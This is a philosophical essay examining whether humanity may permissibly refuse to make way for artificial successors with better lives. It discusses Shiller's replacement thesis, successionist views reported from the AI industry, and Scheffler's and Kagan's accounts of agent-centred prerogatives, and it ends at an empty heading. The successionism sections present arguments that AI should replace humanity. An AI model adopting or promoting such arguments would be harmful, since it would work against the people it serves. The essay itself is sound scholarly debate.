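# May humanity refuse to give way to better AI successors? Kagan's challenge to agent-centred prerogatives

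## What does humanity claim when it says it may refuse to be replaced?

Artificial replacement is the proposal that humanity should eventually make room for artificial beings whose lives would go better than human lives do. It is a topic in the ethics of future generations. Many people think humanity could refuse without doing wrong, even if the world would be better with the successors in it. This is a claim about moral permission, and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, supports it.

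### Shiller's argument

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for the proposal from two assumptions and a moral principle. The first assumption is that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, the capacity for happiness and unhappiness, personal relationships, creativity, and free will in whatever sense humans have it. The second is that designers, starting afresh, will find it fairly easy to leave out the traits that make human lives go badly. People age, want things they cannot have, and treat each other cruelly because evolution favoured whatever helped their ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy.

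Shiller grants that artificial consciousness is the controversial part, and he argues for it only briefly. Engineers already replicate the main functions of neurons with growing success, so they should one day be able to build creatures that act as humans do, and it would then be hard to insist that such creatures feel nothing. A sceptic who rejects this can escape the conclusion. But as Shiller rightly points out, the sceptic still has not said what humanity should do if the successors would have experiences, and a better understanding of minds could make that question pressing again.

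The moral principle, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so by giving up comparatively little, even if their choice changes who those future beings are. He defends it mainly by arguing that anyone who thinks it wrong to damage the future for a small present gain should also accept the principle.

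Shiller then argues that human lives fall well below the best possible life, and that well-designed artificial lives would come closer. The land, energy, effort and raw materials that sustain humans are finite, and could instead support artificial beings with far more well-being. Transferring these resources would greatly benefit future generations and, if done slowly, would burden the living rather little. Shiller concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction once such successors are possible, and calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

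Shiller notes a parallel with Julian Savulescu's principle that parents who use reproductive medicine should select, of the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the same reasoning seems to favour the artificial child. Shiller does not rest his case on this parallel, because he thinks the benefits to every later generation count in favour of replacement, not only the benefits to the next one. A utopia that lasted indefinitely would keep adding to those benefits.

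Shiller's thesis is more limited than the word "extinction" suggests. He rules out forcing the change on people who do not want it, and his proposal does not involve suicide. Instead, each generation would be smaller than the last, or parents would raise artificial children in place of biological ones. His principle applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small, so the process has to be possible in relative comfort. He thinks it could be, since the last humans would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. He claims only that stepping aside would be the "good and decent" thing to do, and does not say whether it is obligatory. He allows that humanity may do nothing wrong by staying, and that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have the children they choose.

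Shiller considers three objections. The first is that struggle and failure give human lives their depth. He agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but he doubts that humans happen to face the ideal amount of difficulty, and a designer could give artificial beings whichever imperfections benefit them. The second is that it would be better to perfect humanity with medicine and genetics. He expects building new minds to be easier than repairing old bodies, and even perfected humans would need food, farmland and space. The third is that humans add valuable diversity. He replies that artificial beings could vary more than humans do, and that a token human community could remain for diversity's sake. This last concession is large, because humanity would not be extinct if that community survived. It suggests that where resources go matters most to the argument. The replies also depend heavily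 on designers having very fine control over the minds they make, which Shiller takes for granted.

### Who defends succession now

Shiller presented his argument as speculative. People close to the AI industry now hold related views, some of them much less cautious. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), reported on a symposium about creating a "worthy successor", which the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, that humanity currently carries it, and that AI might carry it much further. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, reads him as claiming that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, which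 goes further than Shiller did. The cosmologist Martin Rees has been a guest on Faggella's podcast. According to Faggella's summary of the interview in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a more diverse future, not losing the human species.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, made a different sort of argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings gain resources and power. He concludes that succession, to AI or to augmented humans, is inevitable. Even if he is right, a forecast gives nobody a reason to think the outcome good. He separately urges people to feel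 positive about it, and he wants the change to be voluntary. He went further in a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, saying that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their disappearance would be OK.

It is hard to tell how many people think this way. Samuel says the view is not a fringe one. Price calls it niche, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told him that its believers are few but hold very influential positions. Shapiro says the number of people voicing it is small but growing. These are impressions from conferences, dinners and social media, and none is backed by a count. Public remarks can also be ambiguous. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in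 *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took this as support for replacing humans, though the post could equally mean that humans should launch superintelligence and carry on living.

The label "AI successionist" does not fit everyone who wants posthumans or AIs to take over. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that many people who want posthumans to take over reject successionism, because they hope to become posthumans by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Others would transfer control without replacing anyone. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AIs that reason carefully about ethics to make most high-stakes decisions, and suggests that humans could keep the resources near them. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes moving to San Francisco and finding that many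 people there regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better available outcomes. This kind of handover raises its own problems, but it would let humans continue having children for as long as they liked.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that advanced AIs are literally humanity's descendants because they inherit human culture. He adds that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even when these turn out very different, which makes succession sound less like a loss. A commenter replied that stretching the word "descendants" to cover AIs gives nobody a reason to care about them as people care about their children. The commenter has the stronger argument. If humanity should make way for AIs, the reason has to lie in how well their lives would go, or in something else of value about them.

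### The terms of the argument

Philosophers discuss the permission to refuse in a vocabulary that they developed for much smaller sacrifices.

*Consequentialism* is the view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, counting everyone's interests equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* illustrates how demanding this is. Under this view, spending an evening watching television is wrong if you could do more good by volunteering at the food bank, and volunteering there is wrong if you could do even more good by delivering medical aid in Africa.

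The *duty to promote the good* requires people to do whatever has the best outcome, again counting everyone equally. Consequentialists think this duty is the whole of morality, while other philosophers accept such a duty alongside others. W. D. Ross, for instance, thought that people have independent duties not to kill, lie or break promises, and must do the most good they can whenever this doesn't conflict with those duties. Suppose a well-off family could send $1,000 to a famine charity and would lose less than the hungry would gain. The duty to promote the good requires the family to send the money, and then to send another $1,000 if they would still lose less than the hungry would gain.

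Most people think morality is less demanding than this. They think you may keep both your kidneys, even though a stranger on dialysis would gain more from one of them than you would lose. An *agent-centred prerogative*, or prerogative for short, is a permission to do less than the best, within limits, because of what you would have to sacrifice. In Peter Singer's well-known example, you could save a child drowning in a shallow pond but would get your clothes dirty, and hardly anyone thinks a prerogative lets you walk on. Giving a kidney to a stranger is *supererogatory*, which means that it is good and admirable but beyond what duty requires. Under consequentialism, no act is supererogatory, because you are always required to do what is best.

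A *constraint* is a prohibition on a kind of act, such as harming, that holds even when the act would have the best outcome. You may not take a banknote from a colleague's wallet to give to charity, even if the charity would do more good with it than your colleague would. Prerogatives and constraints both depart from consequentialism, but a prerogative only permits you to do less than the best, while a constraint sometimes forbids you to do the best.

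Constraints on harm usually rely on a difference between *doing* harm and *allowing* it. If you let down a stranger's tyres and she misses her flight, you have done her harm. If you drive past her when she has a flat tyre and she misses her flight, you have allowed the harm. The result for her is the same, but most people judge the first much more harshly. Shiller calls the distinction highly suspect, and philosophers have argued over it for decades.

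The *non-identity problem* arises because some choices determine who will exist. A couple who wait a year before trying for a baby will have a different child from the one they would have had. Public policy has the same effect on a larger scale. If a country burns more coal, people move, meet and conceive at different times, and after enough generations the population consists of people who would never have lived under a cleaner policy. They inherit a hotter world, but if their lives are worth living, they cannot complain that the policy left them worse off, because without it they would not have been born. Most people still think the policy could be wrong. Shiller uses this example and concludes that the reason to improve the future does not depend on the choice benefiting any particular person.

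The problem arises whether or not humanity is replaced. If humanity stays, the better successors who would have lived never exist, so it has made none of them worse off. If humanity dwindles, the humans who would otherwise have been born never exist either, so they have no more of a complaint than the successors.

### Four things humanity could do

Suppose that a small population of conscious AI beings already exists, and that their lives go much better than human lives. With more land and energy, this population could grow very large. Humans hold the land and energy, and could give them up gradually by having fewer children. Suppose also that, counting everyone's interests equally, the outcome would be best if they did. We can compare four options.

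| Option | What happens | The human population | The AIs that already exist | The AI lives that could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Way | Humans choose to dwindle and release the land and energy | Shrinks to nothing; nobody dies early | Live on | Come to exist in great numbers |
| Refuse | Humans keep the land and energy | Continues | Live on as a small population | Never exist |
| Harm | Humans destroy the existing AIs to keep the same land and energy | Continues | Die | Never exist |
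| Force | Someone compels humans to give way | Shrinks to nothing against its will | Live on | Come to exist in great numbers |

Humans end up with the same resources under Refuse and under Harm, but under Harm they kill to keep them. Killing could serve a purpose because refusal will not always be enough. For example, an earlier generation might have signed a treaty that passes the land to the AIs on a fixed date unless no AIs are left to receive it.

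The claim is that humanity may permissibly choose Refuse even though Give Way would have the better outcome. People often defend refusing without making this claim. Samuel, for instance, writes that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. If this means that there is no impartial standpoint from which the successors' world is better, humanity needs no special permission to refuse, because it isn't turning down anything better. It also needs no special permission if Refuse is simply the best option, perhaps because human life has a worth that no designed life could match. *Why I am not a successionist* comes closer to the claim, because it expresses a preference for a future for humanity's actual descendants even if that future contains fewer total objective "utils", or units of value. It accepts that the alternative ranks higher but still prefers the human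 future. A defence of the claim must still show that humanity may act on such a preference when so much well-being is at stake.

The claim that nobody may force humanity out is another separate claim. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He thinks humans should fight back however advanced the aliens are, because basic rights to life, liberty and property outweigh the aliens' superiority. That is a strong reason to reject Force, but it has no bearing on Refuse, and Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to use force. A rich man has a right that burglars stay out of his house, but he might still be wrong to keep all his money. A permission to do something also doesn't entail a right against interference. Two drivers may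 each take the last parking space, and the one who gets there first doesn't wrong the other.

Shiller's position shows that someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. He thinks humanity should step aside but opposes forcing it to, and he leaves open whether staying would be wrong.

The obvious way to defend Refuse is to appeal to a prerogative, which is a permission to decline the best outcome because of what one would lose by bringing it about. Humanity would lose its future by giving way. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has raised two questions about such permissions that apply here. The first is what justifies them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, every moral view includes promoting the good as at least part of morality, and nobody has managed to justify the additions that would make morality less demanding. The entry notes that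 this assumes, perhaps controversially, that the additions need a justification beyond the intuition that they are correct. Kagan's second question is whether the permission would cover more than refusal. If humanity may keep its land and energy because it would lose so much without them, it would lose just as much if it could keep them only by destroying the AIs.

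## How much better must the successors be before humanity has to give way?

Every plausible prerogative has a limit. None would permit you to let the child drown in Singer's pond example. If humanity relies on a prerogative to refuse, there should be some point at which the successors' world would be so much better that refusing would be wrong. To find that point, we need to state the prerogative more precisely.

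### Scheffler's formula

The best-known statement of the agent-centred prerogative comes from Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Scheffler objects that consequentialism makes each person responsible, without limit, for bringing about the best outcome. He proposes that people may always give their own interests a certain amount of extra weight. They may then decline a better outcome if it would require too great a sacrifice from them compared with how much better it is. He rejects a cruder limit, which would make people follow consequentialism half the time and let them do anything they like for the rest, because it would split each life into two conflicting halves and place no moral limits on the free half.

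Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), finds Scheffler's exact wording garbled. Taken literally, it compares the difference between two amounts with a proportion, and it isn't clear what that could mean. Kagan's repair is simple. Suppose you want to do one act, S, instead of a better act, O, because S is better for you. Consequentialism lets you do S only if the loss to others is no greater than your gain. The prerogative lets you count your own gains and losses at up to M times their real size, so you may do S whenever

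loss to others ≤ M × gain to you.

If the weight M is 1, the prerogative reduces to consequentialism. If M is infinite, you may do whatever suits you, which is egoism. Scheffler wants something in between, and he admits he hasn't said how large the weight should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses ten as an illustration, but ordinary opinion may imply a much larger number. As Kagan points out, most people think they needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, and to someone comfortably off, a life is surely worth far more than ten times that sum.

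You may still do what is best, because Scheffler's prerogative lets you count your own losses at up to M times their real size but doesn't require you to. If you count them at their real size, the best act ranks first. If the extra weight were compulsory, generosity would often be wrong. A woman who gave a kidney to a stranger, for example, would have given her own interests too little weight. Under the prerogative, her gift is supererogatory, meaning good but not required.

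Under the formula, only the size of the losses matters, whether you cause them or merely let them happen. Kagan raises this as a separate objection.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that giving way would reduce the total well-being of the humans now alive by 100 units, and that M is 10. Humanity may then refuse as long as refusing deprives others of no more than 10 times that loss, or 1,000 units. If the successors would gain 600 units, humanity may refuse, even though giving way would make the world better. If they would gain 5,000, refusing is wrong. These gains are calculated after subtracting the well-being of the humans who would otherwise have been born.

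Scheffler's version compares the act you prefer with *every* better act open to you, including those between refusing outright and dying out. A prerogative can therefore protect humanity's survival without protecting all of its holdings. Suppose humanity could let the successors have a desert that people hardly use, and that humanity would lose 5 units while the successors would gain 200. Ten times 5 is only 50, so humanity has to hand over the desert. If giving way completely would bring the successors 600, humanity may still keep everything else, because the successors would lose a further 400 while humans would save 95, and ten times 95 is 950.

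Promises could also reduce the protection. Scheffler suggests that people who take on an obligation voluntarily may lose the right to favour themselves over those they are bound to. They could then break a promise for the general good, but not merely to benefit themselves. If an earlier generation had signed a treaty giving the successors the land, its heirs might be unable to use M to justify keeping it, assuming the treaty bound them at all.

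### Do beings who never exist lose anything?

In Kagan's examples, the same people exist whatever you choose. If you keep your $10,000, the outcome is worse by the stranger's loss minus your gain. But most of the successors would exist only if humanity gave way, so the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that they lose anything if humanity refuses. The formula then has two readings, which give very different answers.

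On the *loss reading*, only losses to someone count. Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 units would go to AIs that already exist, who would enjoy having more energy and more company. The other 4,950 would be in lives that begin only if humans give way. If humanity refuses, others lose only 50 units. This is below the limit of 1,000, so humanity may refuse. It may refuse even if the lives that never began would have contained five million units.

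On the *outcome reading*, we count how much worse the outcome is for everyone except the agent, whether or not any particular being is worse off. All 5,000 units therefore count, and humanity has to give way.

Scheffler's wording favours the outcome reading, because he asks about the "degree of its inferiority" when he compares one outcome with another. Mogensen also adopts this reading in *Moral demands and the far future* (2020). He writes the prerogative as a sum that counts the agent's own well-being in full and divides everyone else's well-being in that outcome by a constant k, which plays the same role as M. Kagan's phrase "loss to others" fits either reading.

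Defenders of humanity may prefer the loss reading, but it makes the prerogative redundant. Even if M is 1, so that humans get no extra weight, they may refuse, because 50 is less than 100. Their permission to refuse rests on the idea that nobody loses anything by not being created, and anyone who accepts that idea can justify refusing without a prerogative.

The loss reading also permits too much. On this reading, humans could keep the desert for a slightly better view, no matter how many splendid lives the desert might have supported. The same reasoning would excuse the coal-burning country, however little it now gains from burning coal.

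Mogensen thinks it makes sense to say that a theory burdens people whose lives are not worth living, even though they would otherwise never have existed. His example is infantile Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal genetic illness that affects about 1 in 320,000 newborns in the United States. In a future containing 10^16 people, that rate would produce more than 30 billion cases. If humans stay, some children will presumably be born to lives like these, while Shiller expects designers of AI successors to be able to leave such suffering out. Medicine might eliminate Tay-Sachs long before that many people have lived. But until it has eliminated every condition of this kind, refusing to give way may still burden someone, even on the loss reading.

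### What happens when the successors are very numerous

On the outcome reading, the prerogative sometimes lets humanity refuse when it would otherwise have to give way, but this permission soon runs out as the number of successors grows. Suppose each extra successor adds 10 units. With 60 extra successors humanity may refuse, with 100 it is exactly at the limit, and with 101 it has to give way. The humans now alive stand to lose 100 units however many successors there are, while the number of successors depends on how long the successors' civilisation lasts and how far it spreads.

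Mogensen uses figures from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show how severe this problem is. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years with at least a billion people on it, at least 10^16 people could still be born. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives on average. To be free to refuse to die for that reduction, you would have to value your own life at more than a hundred million times a stranger's. Bostrom also considers a future in which people's descendants settle other stars and minds run on computers. Even if this has only a 1% chance of being possible, this multiplier, M, would have to be many orders of magnitude larger.

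These figures compare a populated future with an empty one. If humanity refused to give way, the future would be full of humans, so less is at stake, though still a huge amount. Suppose the future would contain either 10^16 successors or 10^16 humans, over the same length of time, and each successor's life would contain twice as much well-being as a human's. The successors' future would then be better by the well-being of 10^16 human lives. About eight billion people are alive today. Even if each of them lost a whole human life's worth of well-being by giving way, M would have to be at least about 1.25 million for humanity to be allowed to refuse.

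Defenders of humanity could perhaps accept an M of that size, however outrageous it sounds, if it gave sensible answers in other cases. Mogensen argues that a very large M gives absurd ones. On ordinary assumptions about risk, someone with a weight of M can't be required to accept a chance of death greater than n/M to save n people for certain. With an M of 1.25 million, you could let a stranger die to avoid a one-in-a-million risk to yourself. With the still larger weights needed for Bostrom's more expansive future, you could let billions die to avoid a risk much smaller than the risk of driving to the supermarket. Mogensen finds this incredible, and it is hard to disagree.

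Denying that extra lives make the world better doesn't help much. *Average utilitarianism* ranks outcomes by average well-being, so adding more people at the same level doesn't improve an outcome. But if the future population is vast, its well-being largely determines the average. Mogensen imagines a trillion people across all of time, nearly all at a well-being level of 10. Curing a thousand early people who would otherwise be at zero raises the expected average by less than a slightly better than one-in-ten-million chance of making everyone in the last nine-tenths of the population 1% better off. Successors with much better lives than humans would raise the average far more than that, and the sacrifices of one generation would hardly lower it.

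### Weights that rise with the cost

A constant M applies the same multiplier to a headache as to a death, so an obvious repair is to let M vary. In his Oxford thesis, *The Demands of Consequentialism*, Mulgan (1994) argued that the costs people face and the value of the outcomes should not bear on the rightness of an act in fixed proportion. He applied this idea to Scheffler's prerogative in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (Mulgan 1997). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the weight rises with the size of the cost, and cites later work by Mulgan, Frances Kamm and Theron Pummer. On such a version, you might have to accept a headache once the benefit to others was five times as great as your cost, but be free to keep your legs or your life until it was twenty or thirty times as great.

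This could deal with Mogensen's supermarket case. If a tiny risk of death counts as a small sacrifice, it gets a small weight, and you have to accept it to save the stranger, even though you could give your own survival far more weight if you were certain to die.

In the worked example, suppose one person would bear the whole cost of 100 units, and that so large a loss has a weight of 30 instead of the constant 10. The limit rises from 1,000 to 3,000, so that person may now refuse a gain of 2,000 but must still accept a gain of 5,000. A higher weight would let them refuse 5,000 too, but some larger number of successors would produce a gain above the new limit. The repair makes M depend on the cost to the agent, but the benefits can keep growing while that cost stays the same.

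An absolute limit would remove this difficulty. Scheffler raises the possibility that some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much others would gain, but he doesn't say whether he believes it. The Encyclopedia's example is being tortured to death, which perhaps nobody has to accept even to save many lives. If losing 100 units is a sacrifice of this kind, the person may refuse to make it even if others would gain 600, 5,000 or five trillion.

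Absolute limits are hard to apply to risks. Even if you never have to accept being tortured to death, almost everyone would say you sometimes have to accept a one-in-a-billion chance of it, at least if many lives depended on it. The limit then has to cover certain or likely losses but let tiny risks be weighed in the ordinary way, with a boundary somewhere between them. That boundary may be vague, but so are the boundaries of many sensible moral rules, and an absolute limit survives this objection better than an enormous constant M does.

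### A gradual decline

Both repairs protect people who face very large losses, but the slow decline that Shiller proposes might not impose any. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and the population would fall from eight billion to a handful in about thirty generations. Humanity would take most of a thousand years to die out, and couples could go on raising families throughout.

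Suppose 100 people lose one unit each, and each person's refusal would deprive the successors of an equal share of their gain. If the total gain is 600, each share is 6. With a constant M of 10, each person may refuse, because 6 is less than 10. But if the weight rises with the size of the loss, a loss of one unit gets a low weight, perhaps 5, and nobody may refuse, because 6 is more than 5. The table gives the largest total gain that the humans could turn down in each case.

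| How the cost of 100 units falls | Constant weight of 10 | Weight that rises with the cost | Constant weight of 10 plus an absolute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person loses 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | No maximum |
| 100 people lose 1 each | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

With a constant weight, the answer is the same however the loss is divided. A rising weight gives less protection when people share the loss. That repair was meant to help agents who face great sacrifices, but it makes it harder for humanity to justify refusing a slow decline. The absolute limit makes no difference here, because nobody's loss comes near it.

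In practice, some people would lose more than others. People who have always wanted a large family could lose a great deal, and the last few generations might be lonely. Losing the freedom to shape the main course of one's own life may also count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers include it. A rising weight could permit the people who face these larger losses to have more children. Humanity might then survive because enough of them used this permission, but not every human would have it. Everyone else would have to stop at one child or have none.

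Small sacrifices can also add up. If you give $1,000 to save one starving person, another will need the next $1,000, and you could end up giving away most of what you have. Some philosophers therefore propose limiting how much a person can be required to sacrifice over a lifetime, or letting people give their own interests more weight the more they have already sacrificed. These proposals help someone who faces the same demand repeatedly, but a gradual decline of humanity spreads the losses across generations, and a woman in the twelfth hasn't borne the losses of the third. To add the losses together, we would have to treat them as losses to humanity itself, which raises the question of whether a species can have a prerogative at all. The end of humanity could also matter more than the total of the small sacrifices that led to it.

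### Does a better future create a duty?

The stakes could be so large that prerogatives hardly matter. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in the most important decisions people face today, they ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future. To get from the claim that an option would be best to the claim that people ought to choose it, they rely on the principle that when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious constraints apply, and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, people ought to choose something close to the best option. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes and defends this principle.

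Refusing a slow and voluntary decline seems to be such a case. The stakes are huge, humans would violate nobody's rights by having fewer children, and the sacrifice for each of them could be modest.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against an earlier version of the principle, using a case from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left to run. Many people think you ought to rescue him however many viewers are watching. Mogensen argues that, with enough viewers, it would still be a better outcome if the match continued. He replaces Jones's pain with slightly milder pain for many more people, then with something milder still for even more, until he reaches mere annoyance for an immense crowd. If each step makes things worse, the crowd's annoyance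 is worse than Jones's pain. So you could be right to choose the worse outcome however large the difference in value. The case also counts against the 2021 wording, because leaving Jones where he is violates no constraint and requires no great sacrifice from you.

But this does little to help humanity's case. The viewers would lose only part of a football match, while the successors would gain entire lives. The many humans who would each lose a little resemble the viewers more closely, if anyone in the replacement case does. Mogensen himself thinks the main issue is instead the non-identity problem, and his argument about that is much more useful to defenders of humanity.

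Mogensen imagines a woman, Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers well-being, though he acknowledges that some philosophers deny this. He agrees that it would be better for Hiroko to wait, but argues that she may not have to. If waiting meant having no child, she could permissibly have the blind child. If her only choice were between a sighted child and none, she could permissibly have none. It would be surprising if she could permissibly choose the blind child over no child, and no child over the sighted child, but not the blind child over the sighted one.

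Mogensen doesn't claim that this proves his conclusion, because being permitted to choose A over B, and B over C, doesn't always mean you may choose A over C. You may play video games instead of saving a life at great risk to yourself, and you may miss lunch with a friend to save that life, but you may not miss the lunch to play video games. Still, he thinks anyone who says Hiroko must wait needs to explain why the inference fails in her case, and he finds the available explanations unconvincing.

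To explain how waiting could be better without being a duty, Mogensen draws on Joshua Gert's distinction between a moral reason's power to *justify* an act that would otherwise be wrong and its power to *require* an act that would otherwise be optional. For example, the chance to save a life at great personal risk is a strong enough reason to justify breaking a promise, but too weak to require you to give up your afternoon. On what he calls the Non-Requiring View, good new lives make the world better and can justify creating them, but can never require it. Humanity could then accept that the successors' world would be better and still refuse to give way, however many successors there might be.

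A large total difference in value doesn't easily defeat this view. Mogensen argues that if Hiroko may conceive without waiting once, she may do so whenever she faces the same choice, and over enough repetitions the difference in value becomes as large as you like. Humanity would continue through a very long series of similar choices, in which parents have human children when they could have raised artificial ones with better lives. The argument is persuasive, but not conclusive. Many people may each take a bucket of water from a lake, although it would be wrong for them to empty it. Similarly, someone could accept that each couple may have a human child but deny that every couple may do so for a million years.

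People's intuitions favour the parents. Mogensen notes that people are much more inclined to think Hiroko should wait if her child would otherwise have a disability than if waiting would give her a child with unusually sharp senses. An ordinary human child falls short of the successors but not of any human norm. But Mogensen knows of no standard of normality that could matter so much morally. If none exists, people may have to accept either that Hiroko needn't wait even to avoid having a child with a disability, or that parents must aim for the best child they can have.

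The forum post argues against a similar position, which it attributes to Charlotte Unruh, that the duty to help others leaves people some freedom over whom to help and how much, even when helping would require little sacrifice. It gives the example of a person whose finger rests on a button that would send a robot to rescue someone who is drowning. Not pressing the button would be indecent, and an interest in promoting music instead would be no excuse. The drowning person already exists, however, so the case doesn't show that anyone has to create successors. To extend the argument to successors, the post claims that if people can have a reason to spare a possible child a miserable life, for that child's own sake, nothing in principle prevents them from having a reason to give a possible child a happy one.

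Whether Mogensen's view works depends largely on whether these two reasons are alike. In a second version of his view, preventing a miserable life can be a duty, but creating a happy one can't. Most people share that intuition about families, and few think a couple does wrong by staying childless. On this version, the good in most human lives can also justify having children in general, even though some will suffer terribly. But the intuition is less secure when no sacrifice is involved. If humans could fill a lifeless planet with flourishing beings by pressing a button, without anyone having to sacrifice anything, then under the Non-Requiring View they may choose not to. Many people who would never tell a couple to have a child may find that hard to accept. The view also makes it difficult to explain why it would be wrong to leave later generations with poor but bearable lives for a trivial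 gain today.

The post also replies that good people want to do more than the minimum required of them, so if one option would do vastly more good, they will want to choose it whether or not they have to. Mogensen could agree with much of this, because he thinks Hiroko has more moral reason to wait. Humanity might therefore be free to refuse and still have better reasons to give way.

The Non-Requiring View also carries a risk for humanity. On this view, good new lives can justify acts that would otherwise be wrong, in proportion to how good the lives are. Trillions of excellent lives might therefore justify forcing humanity to make room for them. To rule this out, defenders of humanity would need a constraint against force that no amount of good could override.

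## Why does Kagan say that nothing justifies the permission?

A value for M determines how much extra weight humanity may give its own losses, but it doesn't explain why humanity may give them any extra weight. Kagan thinks most moral philosophers never explain this. They notice that consequentialism clashes with what nearly everyone believes about sacrifice, and they add a permission to their theories without defending it. He agrees that people have this intuition, but he denies that having it justifies the permission.

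### What a justification has to explain

In his 1984 essay, Kagan says that a justification for the permission must explain three things. The first is why people may sometimes decline to do what is best. The second is why they are sometimes not allowed to decline, since anyone who isn't an egoist thinks you must save a life when you would lose nothing by doing so. The third is why people who may decline are still free to make the sacrifice, and are admirable if they do. An argument for one of these claims often rules out another.

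In the worked example, the humans now alive lost 100 units by giving way, and M was 10. A defender of humanity then has to explain why humanity may refuse when others would gain 600 units, why it must give way when they would gain 5,000, and why a generation that chose to give way for the sake of 600 would do nothing wrong. Some people would reject the last claim because they think that humans who let their species die out would betray the ancestors who kept it going. But that is an argument for a duty to survive, and such a duty needs a different defence from a prerogative, which only permits survival.

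### Comparing the reasons on each side

David Heyd's *Supererogation* (1982) was the first systematic study of acts that go beyond duty. Kagan counts roughly eleven arguments in it for the permission and thinks even the best of them are half-baked. In one of the more interesting ones, Heyd distinguishes reasons to promote everyone's welfare from reasons of autonomy, which support pursuing your own ends. He thinks the welfare reasons are morally superior, but that the two kinds have no common measure of strength. If so, neither outweighs the other, and you may act on whichever you like.

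This would explain why humanity may either refuse or give way, but not why it would ever have to give way. If the reasons have no common measure, humans may keep a desert they hardly use, no matter how much the successors would gain from it and how little humans would lose. Kagan asks how reasons with no common measure could acquire one merely because the stakes on one side shrink. Heyd accepts some duties to help others, so his argument conflicts with the rest of his theory.

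Heyd also suggests that morality secures only the minimum that a society needs to survive. Kagan replies that this minimum is far too low, because society would survive even if people never saved strangers whom they could save without any sacrifice. Heyd also argues that it would be unjust to make anyone work constantly for others, just as it would be unjust to punish an innocent person for the general good. Kagan answers that this counts against imposing a sacrifice on someone, but not against that person having a duty to make it. Similarly, the injustice of Force doesn't show that humans may choose Refuse.

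Thomas Nagel's lectures *The Limits of Objectivity* (1980) avoid Heyd's problem but have the opposite one. Nagel distinguishes *agent-neutral* reasons, which apply to everyone, from *agent-relative* reasons, which apply only to particular people. If you have a bad headache, everyone has a reason to want it to stop. If you want to become a first-rate pianist, you have a reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care whether you do. Nagel thinks you may pursue your own projects when your agent-relative reasons outweigh the agent-neutral reasons against doing so.

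Nagel compares the strengths of the two kinds of reason, so he can explain why you must sometimes help. But Kagan points out that if your agent-relative reasons are stronger, making the sacrifice would mean disregarding them. Suppose humans' reasons to carry on outweigh the reasons to bring about the successors' better world. Then the permission to refuse becomes something close to a duty, and a generation that generously gave way would be making a mistake.

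Nagel also has to explain why the pianist's desire gives other people so little reason to help. He answers that people adopt desires like this one, while a desire to be free of pain simply arises in them. Kagan finds no explanation in this, since Nagel seems only to repeat that people who don't share a desire don't share the reasons it provides. The distinction would give humanity's case weak support anyway. Many people never chose to want children, or to want human life to continue after their deaths, so these desires may be more like the desire to be free of pain. Everyone would then have a reason to want them satisfied, but an impartial calculation already includes that reason.

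One repair is to say that the reasons have only imprecise strengths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar view to Derek Parfit. Suppose humans' reasons to avoid a loss are somewhere between 5 and 15 times as strong as impartial reasons to prevent an equal loss. If humans would lose 100 units by giving way, they must give way when others would gain more than 1,500, and may either give way or refuse when others would gain between 500 and 1,500. But if others would gain 300, the reasons to refuse are definitely stronger, and giving way would be wrong even though it would make the world better. The Encyclopedia also raises the question of whether ordinary permissions depend on such an obscure claim about imprecision.

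Another repair is to separate what people morally may do from what they have most reason to do. Michael Slote and Douglas Portmore have defended versions of this view in which you may always do what moral reasons favour, even when your reasons as a whole favour something else. A generation that gave way for 300 units would then do nothing immoral, but it would act against the balance of its reasons. Many people would deny that such generosity is irrational.

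### A permission with a weight

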